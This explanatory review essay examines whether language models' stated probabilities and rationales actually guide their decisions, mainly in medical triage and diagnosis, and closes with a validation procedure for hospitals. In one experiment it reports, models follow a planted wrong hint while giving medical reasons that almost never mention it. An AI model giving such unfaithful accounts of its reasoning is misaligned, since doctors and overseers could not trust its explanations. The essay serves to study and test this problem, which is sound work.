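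The triage results show how this could mislead. ChatGPT Health seemed to put the most weight on avoiding unnecessary visits when judged by what happened to patients, but the models the researchers tested, including GPT-5-mini, all put moderate to strong weight on safety when judged by their own stated probabilities. The product's hidden instructions may explain some of the difference. But a model that understates the risk in real emergencies can miss many of them even if it refers patients at quite low stated probabilities, and most of the models were poorly calibrated.

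The same problem affects the experiments with supplied probabilities. Yamin and colleagues attribute the change in inferred error weights to a change in preferences. The weights could also have changed because the stated probability was never the belief behind the baseline decisions, in which case the baseline weights were wrong.

They made several checks on the costs inferred in the diagnosis tasks:

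- **Random noise:** They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the stated probabilities. This changed the baseline cost ratios by at most 1 to 2.5%.
- **Averaging:** They replaced each stated probability with the average of five. Both ratios changed by less than 2%.
- **A different question:** They mentioned the costs when asking for the probability. The typical change in FN/FP was between 0.12 and 0.20 for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, but 0.59 for Llama 4.

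The first two checks show that random variation has little effect on the results, although the added noise was only about half as large as the usual spread between repeated answers. Neither would detect a consistent bias, because a model that always understated risk by 10 points would do so in all five answers. Llama 4 did badly on the third check, which is more demanding. Its stated probabilities moved by 0.22 when the prompt mentioned costs, as much as when the prompt announced a scoring rule.

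Giving a model several different weightings of the errors could partly separate the two faults. If the model adopted every weighting but understated risk by 10 percentage points, all its thresholds would be 10 points too low. If it ignored the weightings, its threshold would not change. In the triage study, the thresholds of Anthropic's Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough. The models may have adopted the weightings only partially, but a model that adopted them fully would show the same pattern if it stated probabilities closer to 50% than it believed.

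### Measuring both faults in one reply

A more direct approach is to state the penalty for each kind of error and ask the model for its probability and decision together. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, testing six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on cases from 20 fields, including medicine, finance and education. In one case, a student has passed none of nine courses. The penalty is 100 for giving unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout, so the model should offer support if it puts the risk of dropping out above 9.1%.

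The researchers first asked the model for a probability without saying how bad each kind of error would be. In a new conversation, they added that information and asked for both a probability and a decision. The evidence was the same in both conversations, so a change in the probability is a fault in the estimate. If the decision contradicts the probability given in the same reply, the fault is in the weighing of errors.

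The models had faults in both their probabilities and their weighing of errors. When they replied without written reasoning, their probabilities moved by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation could explain, and between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated with them. Neither unknown costs nor a different line of thought in another conversation can explain those contradictions. When prompted to compare expected values step by step, three of the models contradicted their stated probability in only 5 to 8% of cases. These three could apply the costs to their stated probability when they wrote out the calculation, but often didn't when they replied directly.

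Training reduced both faults. The researchers trained each model on its own original probability and the decision it implied, so that the model learned to act on its estimate whether or not that estimate was accurate. The models trained to reply directly contradicted themselves about as often in new fields as in familiar ones. When the payoffs took an unfamiliar form, such as a bet for a model trained on other kinds of choice, they still made errors in 16 to 43% of cases. The stability of their probabilities hardly changed with new forms of payoff but became two to three times worse in new fields. If a single weakness had caused both faults, both would probably have worsened in the same situations.

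In a further test, the researchers removed one or both costs from half of the prompts and added irrelevant details, such as how long an intervention takes. The correct response to those prompts was to state a probability, say which costs were missing and make no decision. When replying directly, models identified which costs were present or missing in only 11 to 43% of cases before they were trained for this task, and in 85 to 99.7% afterwards.

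## Whether the gap closes as models become more capable

Many of the contradictions described so far come from small or older models, so they may disappear as models improve. Smolin and Wilder looked for signs of this in nine models: Gemma 3 in three sizes (4B, 12B and 27B), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They tested whether one hidden number per case, the latent belief, could predict all of a model's answers about that case. It mostly could for the most capable models, but the weakest models' answers were much harder to predict.

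### One belief behind sixteen answers

The researchers used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, a model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease and should be screened for it. The second is Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. The model reads part of the transcript of a game between AI systems, limited to what one player knows, and judges whether another player is a werewolf. In the third, the model forecasts the results of social-science experiments. In one experiment, some people read a news story about rising share prices and others read one about mobile networks, then everyone rated how blue-collar workers had fared over the past year. The model judges how likely it is that the first group gave the higher average rating.

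Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was: as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a five-point scale from "Very unlikely" to "Very likely". One asked for a decision without mentioning stakes, and the other twelve asked for one under stated stakes. Every prompt told the model to give its reasoning first.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model with a latent belief z, between 0 and 1, for each case. It treats the stated probability as a random draw from a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1:

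stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

The draws average z, and φ controls how closely they cluster around it. If z is 0.30 and φ is 20, the draws have a standard deviation of 0.10, about the same as the spread between repeated answers in the diagnosis tasks.

For a decision between acting and not acting, the formula is

ln(odds of acting) = α + β × ln(odds of z)

The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), and β must be positive, so a higher belief always makes acting more likely. At some threshold t the model is equally likely to act or not, and the formula then becomes

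odds of acting = (odds of z ÷ odds of t)^β

Suppose the threshold is 0.20 (odds of 0.25) and the latent belief for a patient is 0.30 (odds of 0.43), so the ratio of the odds is 1.71. If β is 2, the odds of screening are 2.9, so the model screens such a patient 75% of the time. If β is 10, it does so more than 99% of the time. The larger β is, the more consistently the model's choices depend on whether its belief is above or below the threshold.

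This approach accounts for noise in a single stated probability. Suppose a language model states a 0.30 probability of disease for each of two patients. It recommends screening the first at every threshold it is given and calls disease "Somewhat likely". It recommends against screening the second at a threshold of 20% and calls disease "Very unlikely". The fitted statistical model would estimate a belief above 0.30 for the first patient and below 0.30 for the second. The difference then counts as error in the stated probability, not as extra information in the decisions.

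The formulas are deliberately rigid, because a flexible enough formula could reproduce any behaviour from a single number. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves and a second hidden number for each case, but neither change detectably improved the predictions. The second number should have helped if stated probabilities came from one assessment and decisions came from another that often disagreed with it.

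### How well the belief predicts

The researchers fitted the formulas separately for each model and domain on about 320 cases and tested them on about 100 others. For each test case, they inferred the latent belief from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then inferred the belief from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. They scored the predictions with the concordance index. Among pairs of cases where the model's actual answers differ, this is the share that the prediction puts in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5.

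Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained about 60% to 90% of the variance in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and the ranking roughly followed the models' scores on a general capability index. In the weaker models, the chance of acting rose only slightly and unevenly as the latent belief increased. The stronger models came closer to switching from not acting to acting once the belief passed a fixed threshold.

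Smolin and Wilder also checked how much of this predictive performance one stated probability could achieve alone. In the best models, it achieved over 90% of the concordance above chance (0.5). For example, if all the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.86, the share would be 0.36/0.40, or 90%. For weak models, the stated probability was a considerably worse summary.

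This is the best evidence so far that a stated probability can stand for what guides a model's choices, though it covers only how well the probability predicts the model's other answers, not how well it predicts the outcome. The researchers also tested whether the latent belief was sufficient. In highly capable models, the association between decisions and outcomes that remained after accounting for the belief averaged less than 5% of the outcome's base rate. This test was easier to pass than the one for a single stated probability, because the researchers had inferred the belief from all 16 answers, including the decision being tested.

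The formulas also predicted decisions in situations they had not been fitted to. For this test, the researchers used one α and one β for all prompts with stated stakes, and the formula compared the latent belief with the threshold each prompt implied. They fitted it on two domains and tested it on the third, or held out one way of describing the stakes. It still ranked the most capable models' decisions almost perfectly, but its predictions for weaker models became significantly less accurate.

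The low scores of weak models have more than one possible cause. If a model gives nearly every patient the same risk, the differences between patients are small, so random variation could produce a low concordance even if all the model's answers came from the same belief. Selection could also have raised some scores, because the researchers kept only the cases where all 16 replies followed the required format. DeepSeek V3.2 kept at least 97% of its cases in every domain and GPT-5.6 Terra kept all of them, but Llama 3.1 70B kept only 63% in Werewolf and 80% in forecasting. If Llama's formatting mistakes were mainly on difficult cases, its published scores are too favourable.

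The trend may also depend on whether models are told to reason first. In the training study by Yamin and colleagues, when untrained models replied without reasoning, larger ones contradicted their stated probabilities almost as often as smaller ones. When they reasoned step by step, the smaller models still made errors in 15% to 50% of cases, far more than the larger ones. Greater capability may therefore help mainly by making a model better at working out what its estimate implies.

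### Three ways to state the same stakes

The twelve prompts with stated stakes come in matched sets of three. Suppose a Werewolf player called Alex knows that two of the six other remaining players are werewolves. Almost nobody has spoken yet, so the chance that Jamie, one of the six, is a werewolf is about a third. In the first prompt, the model is told to vote to eliminate Jamie if that chance is at least 20%, which it is. In the second, the model can take a bet that wins 4 points if Jamie is a werewolf and loses 1 if not. It should accept, because the average gain is 4 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3, or 0.67 points. In the third, sparing a werewolf is 4 times as bad as eliminating an innocent player. The expected loss is 1.33 from sparing Jamie and 0.67 from voting against Jamie, so the model should vote to eliminate.

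All three switch at 20%. The other matched sets replace the 4 with 2, 9 or 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 10% and 5%.

For each prompt, they then estimated the threshold, the latent belief at which the model was equally likely to act or not. They show results for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were closest to those in the instructions, and in the strongest models the thresholds largely stopped differing between the three descriptions. Weaker models had different thresholds for equivalent prompts, and often needed a higher belief to accept a bet than to act under the other two descriptions. A risk-averse agent would do the same, so Smolin and Wilder do not call this irrational.

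If, as they suggest, a weaker model has a single degree of belief but translates it inconsistently into numbers and payoffs, its stated probabilities could still help rank patients by risk, though applying a fixed threshold to them would be unsafe.

Other kinds of framing still affect capable models. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice in 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and consumer rights. They described the same odds in two ways, such as a 60% chance of a good outcome and a 40% chance of not achieving it. The model could recommend the action, advise against it or say it was uncertain. Overall, the recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of comparisons. This rate did not fall steadily as capability increased. It was 33.4% for GPT-5, 29.2% for the smaller and older GPT-4.1-mini, 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini,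 and between 21.6% and 32.6% for the other four models.

The two results are compatible. Smolin and Wilder varied how the prompt described the stakes and gave the model two options. Zhang and colleagues varied how the prompt described the probability, said nothing about how to weigh the outcomes, and allowed "uncertain" as an answer. About 98% of the changes were into or out of "uncertain", and the advice switched between yes and no in only 0.6% of comparisons. If the model had been given only two options, many of those shifts might not have changed its choice. They are still a problem for someone seeking advice, because a model that moves from "uncertain" to "no" has given a different recommendation on the same facts. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the probabilities in a standard form, which reduced how often the advice changed from 34.2% to 6.7%.

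### Two lines of reasoning about one patient

A model can also reach different conclusions about a case when the wording stays the same, because it writes different reasoning each time. Smolin and Wilder measured this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases from each domain. They asked each model how likely the event was and had it write five separate pieces of reasoning, without telling it to settle on a number. They then asked for a probability five times from each piece of reasoning, which gave 25 stated probabilities per case, or 750 for each model in each domain.

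Typically, about half of the variance in the model's stated probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning text it had written before answering. For example, suppose repeated answers about one patient have a standard deviation of 0.10. If half of the variance comes from the reasoning text, the average answers for different texts have a standard deviation of about 0.07, and so do repeated answers following the same text.

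For the man in hospital with the prolonged QRS duration, the model might focus on the electrocardiogram in one conversation and arrive at a 0.37 probability of disease. In another, it might focus on what the description leaves out and arrive at 0.23. If it states 0.37 in the first conversation and diagnoses no disease in the second, each reply could faithfully reflect the belief it reached in that conversation, even though the two look inconsistent. This variation between conversations is one source of noise in any comparison of stated probabilities with decisions.

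In a second experiment, the researchers sampled 20 reasoning texts for each case and asked all 16 questions after each one. They then used the model's answers about likelihood to predict its decisions, and its decisions to predict those answers. They made each prediction using answers that followed either the same reasoning text or a different one about the same case. Answers that followed a different text were still useful, which suggests that a model tends to form similar beliefs about a case in different conversations. Answers that followed the same text usually gave better predictions, sometimes by a wide margin.

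That improvement is evidence against the idea that the high concordance scores come from two unrelated processes that are both good at spotting high-risk patients. Such processes wouldn't explain why a particular piece of reasoning shifts both answers for the same patient in the same direction. The reasoning text must affect both answers, and steering experiments could test whether it does so through a single internal state.

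Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute a belief to a particular conversation as well as to the model in general. Anyone testing faithfulness should therefore ask both questions after the same reasoning text. The experiment doesn't show whether the most capable models vary less, because it included neither GPT-5.6 model. A share of one half is also compatible with very little variation overall.

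### Why models might follow thresholds here and ignore penalties elsewhere

These results seem to conflict with RiskEval, in which Wang and colleagues found that models kept answering exam questions however heavily the prompt penalised errors. Capability could account for some of the difference, but the tasks also differed. Smolin and Wilder used thresholds from 5% to 33%, while the failures in RiskEval came at penalties of 10 and above, where the threshold is over 90%. Smolin and Wilder also had the model judge an outside event, such as a patient's illness, while in RiskEval it judged its own answer.

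The overlap between the two studies' threshold ranges is less useful than it appears. RiskEval included a penalty of 0.1, which implies a threshold of 9%, but a model that answers every question looks consistent at that threshold even if it ignores the penalty. Smolin and Wilder's models had to distinguish more between cases. In their kidney-disease test cases, 18% of the patients were ill, so thresholds between 5% and 33% should separate the patients a model would screen from those it would not. In all but 15 of the 351 combinations of model, domain and decision prompt, the model made each of the two decisions in at least six test cases.

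How hard a threshold is for a model to follow may depend on which choice the model already tends to make. A model that tends to answer has to act against that tendency when the penalty for a wrong answer is high, but not when it is low. A high threshold is not harder in itself, because any threshold for answering can be restated as a threshold for abstaining. Answering only when the chance of being right is above 91% is the same as abstaining whenever the chance of being wrong is at least 9%.

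The training study by Yamin and colleagues provides some evidence that models can handle high thresholds for outside events. It used five pairs of costs, which set thresholds of 9%, 17%, 50%, 83% and 91%, so two fifths of the prompts had a threshold above 80%. Before training, the three most consistent models contradicted themselves in at most 8% of cases when they reasoned step by step. Even if all those contradictions came at the two highest thresholds, the rate there would be at most about 20%. But few events are likely enough to justify action at 91%, so a model that rarely acted would also have done well at that threshold.

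Evidence on models' own answers is less favourable. Moon gave twelve versions of small open models short factual questions and stated a threshold for answering. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, though abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise. Without the line, raising the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Models sometimes declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which an agent with fixed beliefs would never do if it followed the rule exactly. One version did this on 40% of questions.

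Moon also told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be right and asked whether to give it. A score of 1 means the model's choices switched exactly as the threshold required, and 0 means the threshold had no effect. When the models saw the question and their own answer, the average score was 0.04. When they saw only the numbers, it was 0.18, and scores for the versions of Tulu 3 rose from between 0.03 and 0.05 to between 0.30 and 0.51. Seeing a real question and answer made these models less responsive to the threshold. This may be because the answer was their own, and they may also have formed a view of it that competed with the probability in the prompt.

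Larger models respond more to confidence thresholds for their own answers, but not reliably. Moon describes a test by Adam Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, yet all scored worse at thresholds of 75% and 90% than if they had never answered. Models can also abstain too often. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer multiple-choice questions only if its confidence exceeded 10%, it abstained on 47% of them, according to Moon. The questions had four options, so coherent probabilities would give the best option at least 25%, and the model should have answered every time.

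Newer models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests eight models on Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, GPT-5.6 Terra never abstained, the larger GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, Claude models on 36% to 49%, and OpenAI's newer Astra on 63%. When the researchers replaced the correct option with a wrong one, each model's abstention rate rose by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, so GPT-5.6 Terra still answered at least 88.9% of the questions that had no correct option. Yet Terra came closest to following stated thresholds for kidney disease and Werewolf. The figures suggest that its good decisions about outside events may not carry over to its own answers, although they don't show how it would respond to a rising penalty.

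### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test would give the same models both kinds of judgement at both low and high thresholds. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Outside event, 90% | Own answer, 10% | Own answer, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High thresholds are difficult | Acts too often | Follows the threshold | Answers too often |
| A model's own answers are different | Follows the threshold | Answers too often | Answers too often |
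| Only weaker models fail | Strong models follow it | Strong models follow it | Strong models follow it |

The cases would need stated probabilities on both sides of each threshold, because otherwise a model that always made the same choice could look consistent. A 10% threshold, for example, requires questions so hard that the model often puts its chance of being right below 10%. The researchers should also have the model reason about each case once and replay that text before every question, so that differences between conversations aren't mistaken for inconsistency.

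A further condition could test whether it matters that the answer is the model's own. Researchers would present one of the model's earlier answers as a student's and ask the model whether to submit it under the same penalty. The content and the chance of being right would be unchanged. If the model withheld the answer labeled as a student's at 60% confidence but submitted its own at the same confidence, this would show that it can apply the threshold but does not apply it to its own answers.

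DeepSeek V3.2 would be a good model to start with because both studies tested it. Researchers already have its decisions on kidney disease at low thresholds and on exam questions at high thresholds, so they need only test it on kidney disease at high thresholds and on exam questions at low ones.

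## What this means for trusting a model's explanations in medicine

A doctor asks a model whether a patient needs an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. The model recommends against it and explains, "I put the risk of heart disease at 20%." The doctor could take the 20% as the patient's risk and make her own decision. She could also assume that the 20% led to the recommendation, and expect the model to recommend a scan for a patient at 40%. If the patient turns out to have heart disease, a developer might use the same number to work out why the model was wrong. These uses need different evidence, and a model may be reliable enough for one but not the others.

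### The number as an estimate of risk

A doctor who wants only the patient's risk needs an accurate number, however the model produced it. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 exam questions from each of 20 medical specialties and asked them to rate their certainty in each answer from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the lowest calibration errors (0.060 and 0.063) and GPT-4o had the highest (0.127). Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, with 90.4% of answers right, but it ranked fifth for calibration because it was overconfident.

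Specialty mattered even more than the choice of model. The average error ranged from 0.041 in dermatology to 0.141 in social and preventive medicine, so a hospital can infer little about other departments from a good result in dermatology. The lowest errors may be close to perfect, since even a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would show an error of about 0.02 to 0.03 by chance on 100 questions.

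Calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A model that always stated 80% and was right 90% of the time would have an error of 0.10 because it was too cautious. An error of 0.10 therefore doesn't mean that at least one recommendation in ten is "confidently wrong", although Boie and colleagues equate the two.

These ratings also concern the model's own answers to exam questions, while the doctor's 20% concerns a patient. Researchers in this field have long worried about this difference. Gao and colleagues warned in the title of a study first published in 2024 that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability" (the chance of disease before a test). Boie and colleagues cite that study and took their prompt from another of the same period, in which Savage and colleagues compared ways to measure a model's uncertainty about diagnosis and treatment. To learn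 whether the model's stated probabilities are accurate for its heart patients, a hospital has to compare them with those patients' outcomes.

### The number as the reason for the decision

A hospital can use the sufficiency and monotonicity tests to check whether numbers like the 20% could explain the model's recommendations. Yamin and colleagues found that stated probabilities often failed the sufficiency test, though only slightly for the strongest models. They advise users to validate the numbers before treating them as the model's beliefs.

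Even when a model's stated probability is consistent with its decisions, it doesn't show which evidence the model used. A risk of 20% could come from the patient's age, his electrocardiogram or a symptom mentioned in passing. A doctor who knows that the electrocardiogram was faulty can't tell from the number alone whether to disregard the estimate. She could tell from a written rationale, provided that it names the evidence the model used.

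### Testing a written rationale

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

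Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the stated steps often don't drive the answer. But their experiment removes evidence from the question one piece at a time, and exam questions tend to contain several findings that point to the same diagnosis. One question describes a baby with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and large microbe-filled vacuoles in his white blood cells, all signs of a rare immune disorder called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. A model could rely on all of these signs and still give the same answer when any one is missing. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one piece of evidence at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

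They also report that removals helped the models more often than they hurt, which they take as a sign that the rationales were unfaithful. This compares the share of wrong answers that a removal corrected with the share of right answers that it spoiled, and the two shares have very different bases. For ChatGPT the first share was 28 percentage points higher, but only 8 of its 100 original answers were wrong. Its overall accuracy fell by 2 points, so the removals did slightly more harm than good. For Claude and Gemini, the difference between the shares was compatible with zero. Some corrections would also happen by chance, because a model that gets a question right 60% of the time will often correct a wrong answer when asked again with nothing removed.

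In a second experiment, the models first received three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B. When the right answer to the next question was a different option, they chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned the pattern, but the omission was appropriate because the pattern had almost no effect on the answers.

The third experiment is much better evidence of unfaithful rationales. The researchers added a hint to the question, such as "The correct answer is option B", and the hint was sometimes wrong.

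| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Followed the wrong hint | Drop in accuracy | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The hint clearly changed most of the answers, and two of the three models gave medical reasons for those answers without mentioning the hint. The researchers counted mentions by searching automatically for certain phrases. The search may have missed subtle mentions, but that is unlikely to explain a rate near zero. Claude mentioned the hint more often but was no less likely to follow it. In a hospital, a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis could have the same effect, and a doctor might mistake the model's rationale for an independent opinion.

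### What readers can judge

Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the models' replies to 30 medical questions that people had posted online. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople found all three models about equally trustworthy, clear and useful. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. They tended to trust Gemini's replies more when physicians rated them more accurate.

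The researchers describe the physicians' ratings as measures of faithfulness, but the physicians judged whether the replies were consistent, correct, complete and safe. A rationale that leaves out a hint can still be all four. Even readers with medical training won't discover what an explanation leaves out by reading it more carefully.

Other common checks have the same weakness. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that a model's accuracy, the consistency of its repeated answers and its agreement with other models are misleading signs that its explanations are faithful. It tests explanations by deleting text and checking whether the answer changes, much as Afolabi and colleagues do. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reviews the instruments for judging clinical reasoning and finds that their clearest gap is in measuring faithfulness.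 It considers Afolabi and colleagues' experiment the closest existing attempt to fill that gap.

### The reason a model names and the reason that fits its choices

Another way to test a model's stated reasons is to infer from many of its choices what it gives weight to, then compare that with what it says. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, two public policies or two software tools. Each option had four attributes, all rated low, medium or high. For the drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the aim was the best outcome for patients over five years. The model picked an option and named the attribute that mattered most.

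The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems to get a weight for each attribute. For a new problem, an attribute's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference in levels between the options. Suppose the weights are 2 for efficacy, 1.5 for safety, 1 for durability and 0.5 for adherence. Drug A is one level better on efficacy (+2) and two levels better on adherence (+1), but one level worse on safety (−1.5). The total is 1.5, so the model should choose drug A about 82% of the time, and efficacy best explains the choice. If the model names adherence as the main reason, its stated reason doesn't match its behaviour.

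Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. On 100 new problems per theme, the regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute it identified matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time. Asking the model in a new conversation to score how decisive each attribute was did no better (61.3%).

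The 61.0% is hard to interpret because a model could often match by luck. In many problems, the chosen option is better on only one or two attributes. If the levels are evenly distributed, naming any attribute that favours the chosen option would match in roughly 59% to 77% of the problems where the regression predicts the choice correctly. The models matched in at most 76% of those problems.

Differences between models are more informative. GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning named the expected attribute in 85% of policy problems, while GPT-5-nano without it did so in 37% of software problems, less often than chance. The regression predicted both models' choices about equally well (89% and 87%). GPT-5-nano therefore chose according to consistent priorities but regularly named something else as its reason.

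Freedman and Toni also tested how removing an attribute from the options affected the choice. In 314 cases where the model named a different attribute from the one the regression identified, removing the regression's attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the model's. So the stated reason usually had some connection with the choice, but the regression was a better guide to what would change it. The models also rarely named a plainly irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging. But the options were invented and much simpler than a patient's record, which contains many more possible reasons, so a model could more easily name the wrong one.

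### Using the number to test the rationale

A stated probability is easier to test than a rationale because it is on the same scale for every patient. A hospital can collect 1,000 stated probabilities and compare them with the model's decisions for the same patients. Rationales differ from patient to patient, so someone has to edit each case to check whether the cited evidence affected the decision.

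Recording the model's stated probability can make those edits more informative. Removing the baby's silver hair might leave the diagnosis unchanged but lower the stated probability from 0.95 to 0.80. If that drop is larger than the usual spread between repeated answers, it would show that the hair mattered, which the diagnosis alone would not reveal. Measuring that spread requires running each version of the case several times.

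A doctor can also ask what finding would change the model's answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes this from asking for the reasons behind the current answer, because a model might cite relevant facts yet be unable to name a realistic change that would make another answer more appropriate. Suppose the model states a risk of 20% and adds that a heart murmur would raise it above 50%. A developer can add a murmur to the description, ask again in a new conversation and check whether the stated risk rises above 50%.

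### The number as a clue to what went wrong

When a model misses a disease, it may have been too sure that the patient was healthy, or it may have been unsure but failed to ask for more information. These errors need different fixes. The stated probability can help tell them apart, because more information is worth having only if it could change the decision.

Suppose a missed illness is three times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the decision threshold at 25%. A harmless blood test is positive in 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. The table shows the average harm per patient, counting a false alarm as 1.

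| Stated probability | Risk after a positive test | Risk after a negative test | Harm without the test | Harm with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 3% | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

If the estimated risk is 20%, a positive result would change the decision, and the test would prevent nearly two thirds of the expected harm. A model that states 20% but classifies the patient as healthy without requesting the test has made a decision inconsistent with its own estimate. If the estimated risk is 1%, no result would raise it above the threshold, so skipping the test is consistent with the estimate. If many of the patients given a 1% risk turn out to be ill, the model's estimates are overconfident. A single ill patient given a 20% risk isn't evidence of either problem, because one in five such patients should be ill.

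This reasoning works only if the stated probability matches the estimate the model acts on. If a model states 20% but acts on an internal estimate of 1%, its failure to ask would look like unwillingness when the cause is overconfidence.

### Knowing what one doesn't know

Griot and colleagues concluded in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that language models lack the metacognition, or ability to judge their own knowledge, needed for reliable medical reasoning. Their study used a set of questions called MetaMedQA. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports that models in the study could do well on standard medical questions but fail to identify when the right answer was missing, when a question had no answer or when their own knowledge had gaps.

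*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity* reaches a more favourable conclusion with a different test. It uses artificial cases in which the evidence favours one of two diagnoses to varying degrees, and tests whether stated confidence rises as the evidence becomes more one-sided and falls when information is missing or contradictory. Both results can be right. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), which retested MetaMedQA's 1,373 questions on gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-5.5, argues that metacognition consists of several abilities, and that a model may have some without the others. A model might be less confident when it is wrong but still pick an option when none is correct.

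The design of *When Confidence Fails* (2026) can separate overconfidence from reluctance to abstain. It replaces the right answer to a medical question with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and records the model's confidence in whatever it chooses. A model that picks a wrong diagnosis at 95% confidence is overconfident, while one that picks it at 40% has reported low confidence but still not abstained.

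Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, claim to have found overconfidence across a wide range of models. They presented 29 published case descriptions in stages to 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. At each stage, the model had to choose all the correct options from a list. Failure rates were lowest for the final diagnosis and highest for the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), where they often exceeded 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" where a doctor would keep several possibilities open.

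The scoring makes that conclusion doubtful. An answer counted as a failure if it left out one correct condition or included one wrong one. A model that judged each condition correctly 82% of the time would fail on about 80% of eight-condition lists. In a regression on accuracy, differential diagnosis was only about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis. A model that kept too many possibilities open would also have failed. The researchers didn't ask for probabilities, which would have shown how sure the models were. They also left optional reasoning settings off, so the results may understate what the newer models can do.

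However, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, Brodeur and colleagues reported in *Science* in April 2026 that physicians rated one model's differential diagnoses in 76 emergency cases as equal to or better than those of attending physicians. The model's advantage was greatest at triage, when the least information was available. It identified the correct diagnosis or one close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians.

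Models' tendency not to ask questions seems easier to change. Maximin Lange and colleagues designed a framework called BODHI to make models hedge and seek context. *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026) reports that it raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. Both models could evidently ask such questions without BODHI but seldom did. However, a high rate of questions doesn't show that the answers would have changed the models' decisions, and Lange notes that the framework has been tested only on written case descriptions.

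### A validation procedure for a hospital

A hospital or developer that has ordinary access to the model and a set of past patients with known outcomes can check whether a stated probability is usable. For the echocardiogram decision, the procedure could go as follows.

1. Collect patients from the department that will use the model, and describe them with only the information available when the doctor had to decide. Use the same model version, instructions and reasoning setting as in practice.
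2. Ask for the probability of heart disease in a new conversation, without mentioning costs or possible actions. Repeat this about five times per patient. The wording matters: *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that most models became more uncertain about medical questions when they had an explicit option to abstain.
3. Ask for the decision in another new conversation, also several times, with deferral as an option if the model will have that option in practice.
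4. Compare the stated probabilities with the outcomes, separately for each specialty or type of patient. This shows whether doctors can use the number as a risk estimate.
5. Sort the patients by stated probability and check that the model's choices shift in a consistent direction as the probability rises.
6. Run the sufficiency test. Among patients with similar stated probabilities, compare how many were ill among those the model would scan and those it would not. To judge whether a difference is more than chance, shuffle the decisions among these patients 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled data give a difference as large.
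7. State the hospital's own weights for a missed illness and a false alarm, and check that the decisions move to the matching threshold.
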